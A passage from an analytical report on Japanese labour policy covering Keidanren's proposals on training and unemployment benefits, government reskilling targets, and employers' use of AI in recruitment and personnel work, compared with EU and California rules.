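| Professional | Nursing, MBA courses | 50%, rising to 70% after gaining a qualification, for example, and 80% if pay then rises by at least 5% | 400,000, 560,000 or 640,000 yen a year |

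Keidanren wants to ease the conditions for the general training benefit. A worker who takes a 300,000 yen course receives 60,000 yen from it and pays the other 240,000 yen. A first claim requires one year of insured employment. Later claims require three years of insured employment, and more than three years must have passed since the last claim.

If the same worker took a 300,000 yen course every year for three years, they would receive 60,000 yen towards 900,000 yen of fees, or less than 7%. Without the wait, they would receive 180,000 yen. Keidanren argues that easier conditions would help people build skills while employed and become useful to their companies sooner, but it does not propose a new waiting period. The argument is strong for AI courses, because much of a worker's training on the AI systems of 2023 would be out of date by 2026. However, a worker who could claim every year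 would still have to pay 80% of the fees.

A training leave benefit introduced in October 2025 addresses the shortage of time. In *Can the Training Leave Benefit Overcome the "Wall of Time and Cost"?*, Nishino (2025), of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, explains that employees who take at least 30 days of unpaid leave to study receive the same daily amount as if they were unemployed. They must have paid into employment insurance for at least five years, and the benefit lasts 90, 120 or 150 days depending on how long they have contributed. Employees can use it only if their company has a leave scheme, so it depends on companies offering the study leave that Keidanren asks for.

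People outside employment insurance, such as some part-time workers and would-be freelancers, can instead borrow up to 2.4 million yen a year for two years at 2% interest. The state cancels part of the debt if their pay rises after the training. Keidanren wants the government to publicise both schemes and, in its November plan, to check how well they work.

Companies that raise wages can qualify for a tax reduction, and Keidanren's remaining request on training was for the government to keep or enlarge an extra reduction for those that also spend on training. This does not help workers whose employers provide no training, and the request received only one star.

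### Unemployment benefits and dismissal

In a three-star request, Keidanren asks for a higher re-employment allowance, which pays people who find work early a share of their unused unemployment benefits. It does not name a rate. Suppose a jobseeker entitled to 6,000 yen a day for 90 days finds a job after 30, leaving 360,000 yen unused. An allowance of 60% would pay them 216,000 yen, and one of 80% would pay 288,000 yen. Keidanren also wants a review of how many days people can claim, to give them less reason to use up their benefits before returning to work. This suggests a shorter period for at least some of them.

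A higher allowance would reward people who return to work quickly without taking anything from those who need longer. A shorter benefit period would press those who need longer to take whatever job they could find. It would also leave them less time to retrain, which fits poorly with the rest of the plan.

Rengo accepts that workers should retrain as conditions change but objects to using employment insurance to promote mobility. It says the system exists to support unemployed people and keep employment stable. It also says that moves must respect the worker's wishes, and that industries needing staff should offer secure jobs and good pay. It wants training schemes to cover all workers, including non-regular ones. In a labour ministry survey in the plan's annex, 43% of workplaces gave off-the-job training only to regular employees.

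The proposals on dismissal are more contentious but have lower priority. Under Article 16 of the Labour Contracts Act, a dismissal is invalid if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds and is not socially acceptable. An employee who wins such a case is legally still employed, even if neither side wants to work with the other again. Keidanren proposes a system of monetary relief for these cases, in which the contract could end in return for a payment. It also wants guidelines on how Article 16 applies to different conditions of employment and types of company.

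The plan does not specify who could request the payment or how it would be calculated. If only employees could request it, they would gain another option and keep their right to return to their jobs. If employers could request it too, a company could remove someone a court had just protected from dismissal. Unions have long opposed such a system, fearing it would let employers treat unfair dismissal as a cost of business. Rengo did not raise dismissal payments in its reply to the 2026 annual labour report.

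Guidelines would make the outcome of a dispute easier to predict. They might matter a good deal if AI eliminated the job of someone with a narrowly defined contract, because the employer would have less scope to transfer that person. Keidanren does not discuss this case.

### Short-lived skills and the ability to learn

*Strengthening Human Capabilities on the Premise of AI in Society* (April 2026) connects training with AI much more closely. Four members of the government's Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy wrote it: Tsutsui, the economists Toshihiro Nagahama and Masazumi Wakatabe, and the entrepreneur Tomoko Namba. They argue that Japanese education puts too much weight on memorising answers and calculating, which AI does well. They would prioritise the ability to learn new skills over skills that may soon become obsolete.

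This emphasis differs from that of the companies in Keidanren's survey, which wanted courses in AI and content they could use at work. A practical course could serve both aims if it also taught people how to keep learning, but the four authors do not explain how adults would acquire that ability or how an employer would recognise it. Most of their detailed proposals are for schools and universities, and these will do little for a 45-year-old clerk whose work is changing now. For adults, they too suggest certified units of study that companies can use in hiring and pay.

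The four also want workers to move to more productive companies, with a safety net for individuals. They ask for a complete review of mobility, job matching and reskilling support. They would encourage the use of robots and physical AI to save labour and, until these can take over, help more women and older people to work. They also see a need to train more essential workers, so they are not arguing only for moving people into technology jobs.

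In *Commentary on the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy (April 27, 2026)*, Nagahama (2026) added his own proposal for an optional four-day week, partly to give people time to retrain. The joint paper does not address lack of time as an obstacle to retraining.

### Whether retraining pays

There is little evidence that retraining leads to better jobs in Japan. Noishi reports that in the labour ministry's 2026 white paper, only about 20% of people said reskilling had helped them gain a promotion, a higher grade or a pay rise. Some of the others may have studied to keep up with their current jobs. Even so, most people could not expect their employer to reward them for studying.

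According to the white paper, the main reason for not retraining is lack of time because of work or family, named by 59.8%. However, the government's gender equality white paper, cited by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, found that lack of money was the most common obstacle. It reported that 9.6% of women and 15.0% of men had done work-related study in the past year, and that about 24% of each wanted to study but had not. Many people already want to learn, and a campaign to persuade them would not give them the time or money to do so.

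Training in the use of AI is also limited. In finance and insurance, 26.9% of Japanese workers who used AI had received company training in it, compared with 60.5% in the United States. The OECD found that 55% of Japanese AI users who had retrained for AI had used the state's training benefits. This shows that the benefits reach people who want to learn about AI, but not whether those people later changed jobs or earned more.

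The figures on pay after job changes do not show whether retraining raises pay either. They cover everyone who moved, whether or not they had retrained, and people with scarce skills would probably have won higher pay without a course. A proper test would compare people who took a course with similar people who did not, and follow both groups for several years. The government is still preparing to track results. In June 2026, the labour market reform subcommittee said the ministry should add a way to measure courses' effects to the system it uses to approve them.

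The OECD also warns that some workers displaced by AI may struggle to move into more skilled occupations or to another region. It suggests the government consider helping to create jobs that use these workers' existing skills. Keidanren's plan includes no equivalent measure. Such jobs might help more than another training benefit when a displaced worker would otherwise have to start again in a lower-paid occupation.

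### What the government has adopted

The government has been more direct than Keidanren about jobs that AI may eliminate. According to the labour ministry's extract from an economic package that preceded the 2026 reforms, the government warned that generative AI could reduce demand for some clerical workers and promised effective reskilling for a wide range of workers. The ministry's draft *12th Basic Plan for Human Resources Development* also says that automation may reduce some demand for labour.

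One practical result is an online course for non-regular workers, which the labour ministry extended nationwide in May 2026. According to a ministry notice, the course takes about 150 hours over four months and costs 5,000 yen, and participants who need a computer can borrow one for free. The course is closer to Rengo's request for training open to everyone than to anything in Keidanren's plan.

The cabinet's July growth strategy links training to 17 strategic fields, including AI and semiconductors, and to understaffed services such as construction and care. Ministries are to define the skills each field needs and develop courses, and the government will consider extending training benefits to courses the ministries approve. The labour ministry is also drawing up career ladders, starting with tourism and logistics, that set out the skill levels in an occupation and the usual pay at each.

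Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists the strategy's targets for jobs and training:

- Companies' average spending on off-the-job training and support for private study should rise from 19,000 yen per worker in fiscal 2024 to 22,000 yen in fiscal 2029.
- The share of workers, excluding part-timers, who enter a new job from another one each year should rise from 8.3% in 2024 to 9.0% in 2029.
- The share of job changers who earn more should rise from 40.5% to 42.3% over the same period.

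These targets are modest. If prices rise by 2% a year, the training target is a real increase of about 5% over five years. The share of job changers with higher pay rose by 5.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, three times the increase planned for five years.

On 17 November the labour ministry announced a national reskilling campaign, which runs until fiscal 2028. The ministry opened a website the next day and scheduled a forum in Tokyo for 26 November. The campaign has no numerical targets of its own and adds nothing to the benefits already available to people who want to study.

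Keidanren has had mixed success with its requests. The subcommittee backed more use of AI at Hello Work and wider use of the training leave benefit. It did not mention dismissal payments or the three-year wait for training benefits. On unemployment benefits, it recorded the arguments for faster re-employment and for protecting people's income, then asked the Labour Policy Council to reach a conclusion by about the end of 2026. It added that any change must preserve the system's role in supporting unemployed people, as Rengo wanted.

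## Generative AI in the workplace and in personnel decisions

In *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023), Keidanren called on Japan to "move beyond the question of whether to use AI" and to use it in every field. Most of the proposal concerns copyright, computing power and the development of Japanese models. In one passage on work, Keidanren asked government and business to help people retrain and move into industries that grow through AI.

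In the proposal, Keidanren also says that AI should be "human-centric", which its Japanese summary explains as using AI to build a society in which people live happily and nobody is left behind. This aim is so broad that an employer could hardly test a recruitment system against it. Keidanren accepts appropriate regulation of uses that affect human life, human rights or other fundamental matters, but it opposes excessive limits on other uses and favours voluntary efforts and soft law (guidelines without legal force). The proposal does not specify whether decisions on hiring, promotion and dismissal belong to the first group.

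Keidanren (2026) wrote its report of 14 April to promote the use of AI in personnel departments. The report draws on a survey and on interviews with companies and software developers. It also gives "human-centric" a more practical meaning. Citing government principles from 2019, which require AI to respect basic rights and extend people's abilities, Keidanren concludes that AI in personnel work should support human decisions.

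### Which companies use it, and for what

Keidanren surveyed companies that sit on its committees and working groups for labour law and employment policy from 27 November to 15 December 2025. Of the 75 respondents, 46% used AI widely across several business processes and 24% used it in a few. Another 23% had not built AI into any process but let employees use tools such as ChatGPT. Keidanren counts all three groups when it says that over 90% of companies use AI.

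Personnel was the department that most often used AI, at 49 companies, ahead of IT at 44.

| Area of personnel work | Companies using AI | Most common uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment | 25 | Screening applicants (15), supporting interviewers (13) |
| Labour administration | 22 | Answering employees' questions (19) |
| Staff engagement surveys | 21 | No breakdown |
| Training | 20 | Supporting one-to-one meetings (14), recommending courses (11) |
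| Placement | 13 | Matching people to posts (6), drafting job descriptions (5) |
| Evaluation | 13 | No breakdown |
| Pay | 5 | No breakdown |

The report therefore gives no details of how companies use AI in evaluation and pay, where a mistake could directly cost an employee money. The 13 could include both a company that uses AI to tidy up a manager's comments and one that uses it to score employees.

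These results cannot be generalised to all Japanese companies. The 75 respondents are about 5% of Keidanren's members, and 47 of them have at least 5,000 employees. They sit on committees about employment, so they are probably more interested in personnel technology than other members. Personnel staff probably filled in the questionnaire, and they would have known their own department's tools best. With so few respondents, one company's answer changes each percentage by more than a point.

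Broader surveys found much lower use, such as 34.5% in Teikoku Databank's. Kobayashi (2026), a researcher at Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, put adoption of generative AI in 2025 at about 40% of companies in information and communications and 20% in retail. JIPDEC (2026), a foundation that promotes the digital economy, surveyed 1,107 companies in January 2026 and found that 60% were still at a preparatory stage in using AI as an organisation.

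Keidanren's sample looks more typical of large companies on recruitment, where a third of respondents used AI. In Jiji Press' *30% Have Introduced AI in Hiring* (2025), 29 of 100 major companies had introduced AI by the recruitment round for spring 2026, while 56 had no plans to. One of the 56, the restaurant group Zensho, said it preferred to judge applicants through direct communication.

### Why Japan uses less management software

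Keidanren compares Japan with other countries using a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, published by the OECD in February 2025. The survey covers algorithmic management, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* points out that such software need not use AI. The survey's 40% figure for Japan therefore cannot be compared with the 90% in Keidanren's own survey. Keidanren labels the European figure an EU average, but it covers only France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

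| Managers whose companies use software to | Japan | Four European countries | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct, monitor or evaluate in any listed way | 40% | 79% | 90% |
| Allocate work schedules | 20% | 43% | 90% |
| Monitor working time | 19% | 44% | 88% |
| Set targets for workers | 9% | 19% | 74% |
| Reward good performance | 5% | 13% | 83% |
| Sanction poor performance | 1% | 4% | 67% |

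Keidanren's explanation focuses on evaluation in the United States. It suggests that job-based employment gives American companies fairly clear standards for judging performance, and that they have built up the data AI needs by using such systems for years. This is plausible, but job-based employment is also normal in Europe, where few companies use software to reward or punish performance. The explanation also does not show why Japan is so far behind in scheduling, since a company can automate a rota without a detailed description of each post. The OECD attributes Japan's low figure to a less digitalised business sector, which fits the whole table better.

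Keidanren presents the gap as a sign that Japan is behind. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, called the adoption rates in the same survey alarming and worker protections inadequate.

In the OECD survey, the answers of managers who use the software partly support both views. Sixty percent said it improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about it. The most common concern, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. And 27% said they could not follow the software's logic, which is a problem for a policy that relies on people to check the software.

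### AI drafts and a person decides

Keidanren sets out a three-step procedure for using AI in personnel work:

1. People decide what the AI should do and give it the necessary data. For an AI interview, this includes objective and specific criteria.
2. The AI produces a draft, a recommendation or an assessment, such as a report on the interview.
3. A person finds out why the AI reached its result, then makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it.

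The third step requires the most from the employer. Suppose 2,000 people apply, an AI system ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 300 files. The recruiter decides among those 300, but in practice the other 1,700 are rejected because of their ranking alone. To follow Keidanren's procedure properly, the employer would have to have someone look at low-ranked applicants too, which would use up some of the time saved.

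One of Keidanren's own examples departs from the procedure because nobody checks each of the AI's answers before an employee acts on it. The AI answers employees' questions about personnel rules directly, and staff handle only the complicated or sensitive ones. Skipping the check may be reasonable for a question about booking leave, but the AI also has to recognise which questions are sensitive.

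Keidanren also lists safeguards, based largely on the government's guidelines for businesses that use AI. It says companies should not treat people adversely in matters such as hiring, evaluation and placement on the basis of an AI result alone. They should tell employees and applicants that they use AI, and be able to explain roughly what it assesses and which data it uses. They should also name someone responsible and prepare a procedure for complaints. In the survey, 45% of companies had neither an executive nor a senior manager in charge of AI.

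To prevent bias, Keidanren advises companies to keep attributes such as sex and age out of the data, examine past personnel records for skewed decisions, and regularly compare results between groups. The comparisons are essential because leaving out sex does not stop a system from learning it indirectly. A gap in employment, for example, may indicate that an applicant took time off to raise children. To make the comparison, a company also needs to record applicants' sex separately from the AI.

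### JCB, Chugai and Denso

The credit card company JCB used to have employees from outside the personnel department conduct early interviews with graduates. For graduates joining in 2026, it replaced these interviews with HireVue, an AI system. Applicants record answers to set questions. The AI compares what they say and how they say it with data on people regarded as excellent, and ranks applicants by how closely they match. It rates qualities such as initiative and adaptability on a five-point scale, and is meant to ignore facial expressions and personal attributes. Applicants can also take a game-like test of cognitive ability. Recruiters consider the overall score but make the final choice themselves.

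JCB says the change saved about 900 hours of employees' time. It used the time for new events where students meet its staff. The report does not explain how JCB calculated the savings.

Before adopting the system, JCB had both the AI and its staff assess internship participants and found no large difference between their selections. This was a sensible precaution, but it tested only whether the AI agreed with the interviewers, so an AI that copied any biases they had would have passed. Keidanren gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences. JCB now checks regularly for bias and plans to revise its criteria using the scores of employees who have done well. It will have no such evidence about the people it rejected, some of whom might have done just as well.

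The drug company Chugai used generative AI for a task with less direct consequences for individuals. In 2025 it extended job-based personnel rules to non-managers and needed written profiles for about 5,000 posts across the group. The AI drafted them from managers' existing profiles, departmental documents and employees' past goals. Each workplace corrected its drafts, and the personnel department then made the wording consistent across posts of the same grade. Employees can read the profiles and apply for posts, and Chugai plans to have AI suggest suitable ones.

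Chugai reports a large saving of labour but does not say how many hours. Its method could help with the neglected job descriptions found in Keidanren's survey on job-based employment, because easier drafting makes frequent updates more practical. Reviewing 5,000 profiles at half an hour each would still take 2,500 hours. Drafts based on old goals and documents may also describe the work as it was before AI changed it.

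Denso, a car parts maker, built a tool in 2023 to help younger employees who were anxious about their careers. Employees answer a questionnaire, and a statistical method assigns each of them to one of a dozen or more career types. A generative AI system then uses material from past career interviews and information about company schemes to write a report suggesting what each type of employee might do next. Staff check the suggestions before employees see them.

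Denso estimates that providing this support to all employees by hand would take 5,400 hours, compared with 15 using the tool. This is not a measured saving, because Denso had never spent the 5,400 hours. The manual estimate allows about seven minutes for each of its 43,781 employees, far less than a proper career interview takes. The tool is quick partly because it writes advice for types of employee rather than for each individual. Many users found the advice helpful, but some said it was too general, and Denso is changing the tool to draw on the plans of colleagues in similar positions.

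Denso also tested whether AI could counsel employees directly. The test raised concerns about wrong answers on suicidal thoughts and labour disputes, and the company is still deciding what it can safely leave to AI. This is the most useful finding among the cases because it shows where an employer held back and why.

The five other companies report a variety of results:

| Company | Use of AI | Reported result | Basis |
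| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcosmos | Analyses interviewers' expressions, speech and questions | About 10% improvement in offer acceptance and joining rates | Comparison with before the tool, alongside new training |
| Terumo | Matches staff with posts and contacts across the group | 13 global transfers and 43 projects by March 2026 | Company count, among about 30,000 employees |
| Takenaka | Lets managers practise conversations with staff | 80% of users felt they had improved | Users' own opinions |
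| IBM Japan | Answers personnel questions and completes requests | 94% of enquiries resolved, costs cut by about 40% | Company estimate for a system that IBM also helps clients adopt |
| Will of Work | Lets agency workers discuss problems with a chatbot | About 400 concerns found by December 2025 | Company count |

Keidanren collected these as examples of good practice, so they show what companies can do with AI but reveal little about how often it fails. Will of Work's chatbot raises a privacy question, because it can send the company's sales staff the type of problem a worker has described, after softening the wording. The report does not mention whether workers agree to this.

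### Voluntary safeguards and binding rules

Keidanren's report cites the EU and California as having binding rules on AI in employment. The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance evaluation as high-risk. When Keidanren published the report, the obligations for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

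California, by contrast, now applies existing discrimination law to automated decisions, under rules that Keidanren cites and that took effect on 1 October 2025. *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (California Civil Rights Council, 2025) explains that an employer may break the law if its system harms people because of characteristics such as sex, race or disability. Employers must keep the data from these systems for at least four years. Under the rules, a test or puzzle game that reveals a disability may also be an unlawful medical inquiry, so a Californian employer using tests like JCB's would have to consider that risk.

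Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that California's governor signed four more laws on technology at work on 30 September 2026. One of them, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, by the law firm Wiley. Another restricts the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, which ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes as a ban on predicting emotional states from biometric data. Transcosmos, which ranks its interviewers by how much they smile, might have to examine that definition closely if it used the ranking tool in California.

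| Subject | Keidanren's advice | California law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions by AI alone | No adverse treatment in hiring, evaluation or placement | No discipline or dismissal; a person must corroborate decisions that rely mainly on AI (SB 947) |
| Disclosure | Tell employees and applicants that the company uses AI | Tell workers when AI was used to discipline or dismiss them (SB 947) |
| Bias | Check data and compare results between groups | Discriminatory use may be illegal; keep data for four years |
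| Jobs lost to AI | Nothing | Include AI-related information in notices of mass layoffs, relocations and closures (SB 951) |
| Enforcement | A responsible person and complaints procedure inside the company | For SB 947, the labour commissioner, attorney general or local prosecutors |

Keidanren's advice is broader than SB 947 in that it covers hiring and placement. The two differ mainly in what happens when a company ignores them. A Japanese applicant rejected by an AI system must rely on the company's own complaints procedure or on general law, such as the personal information law that Keidanren tells companies to obey. Even in California, workers cannot sue under SB 947 themselves, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

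Voluntary guidance is easier to revise than a law as AI changes, and it costs companies less. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. But a company that already follows Keidanren's advice would have to do little more to meet a legal ban on adverse decisions by AI alone, so the cost would fall mostly on companies that ignore the advice.

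### Consultation, and the staff whose tasks disappear

Keidanren tells employers to explain AI to their staff, gain their understanding and keep listening to them after introducing it. It recognises that employees may see using AI to monitor them, evaluate them or predict resignations as an abuse of power. Yet the report does not mention unions or give employees a say in whether a company adopts a system. On working hours, by contrast, Keidanren trusts majority unions to negotiate exceptions to the law.

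The OECD's study of Japan found that the country lags behind others in consulting workers about new technology, and asked the labour ministry to promote such consultation. In the OECD's survey of managers, almost two-thirds of companies using management software consulted workers or their representatives. Consultation might also serve Keidanren's aim of wider adoption, because staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that Japanese companies without the software gave for not using it. Rengo wants to advance digital technology jointly with employers, which also implies a larger role for workers than receiving an explanation.

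In *AI Should Be "Worker-Friendly"*, a talk at Rengo's research institute in May, University of Tokyo economist Noriyuki Yanagawa (2026) argued that unions should propose how companies redesign work. In his example, AI cuts the daily work of each person in a ten-person department from ten hours to two. Two people could then do the remaining 20 hours of work, and the other eight could move to new work. He said many Japanese companies instead keep everyone in their current roles, which protects jobs for now but does not raise productivity or pay. He also wanted public support to favour AI that makes workers more capable, because investors can earn more from AI that replaces them.

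Keidanren's report says almost nothing about those eight people. On its closing page, it expects AI to take over routine personnel work and tells companies to review what people should do and manage staffing accordingly. It then discusses the need for specialists who can design AI systems and staff who can judge their results. It does not say whether a clerk who now answers employees' questions should expect retraining, a transfer or a smaller department. Among the cases, JCB explains how it used the hours it saved, but IBM does not say what happened to the staff whose work its system took over.

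There is still little independent evidence to help fill this gap. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, introducing a study of two companies in March 2026, said research on generative AI and work was scarce.

A notice requirement like California's would probably cover few of these employees in Japan. It applies to mass layoffs, relocations and closures, whereas a large Japanese company is more likely to transfer its clerks and hire fewer graduates. A duty to consult before introducing AI would also cover transfers and reduced hiring, if the talks dealt with staffing as well as how the software works.
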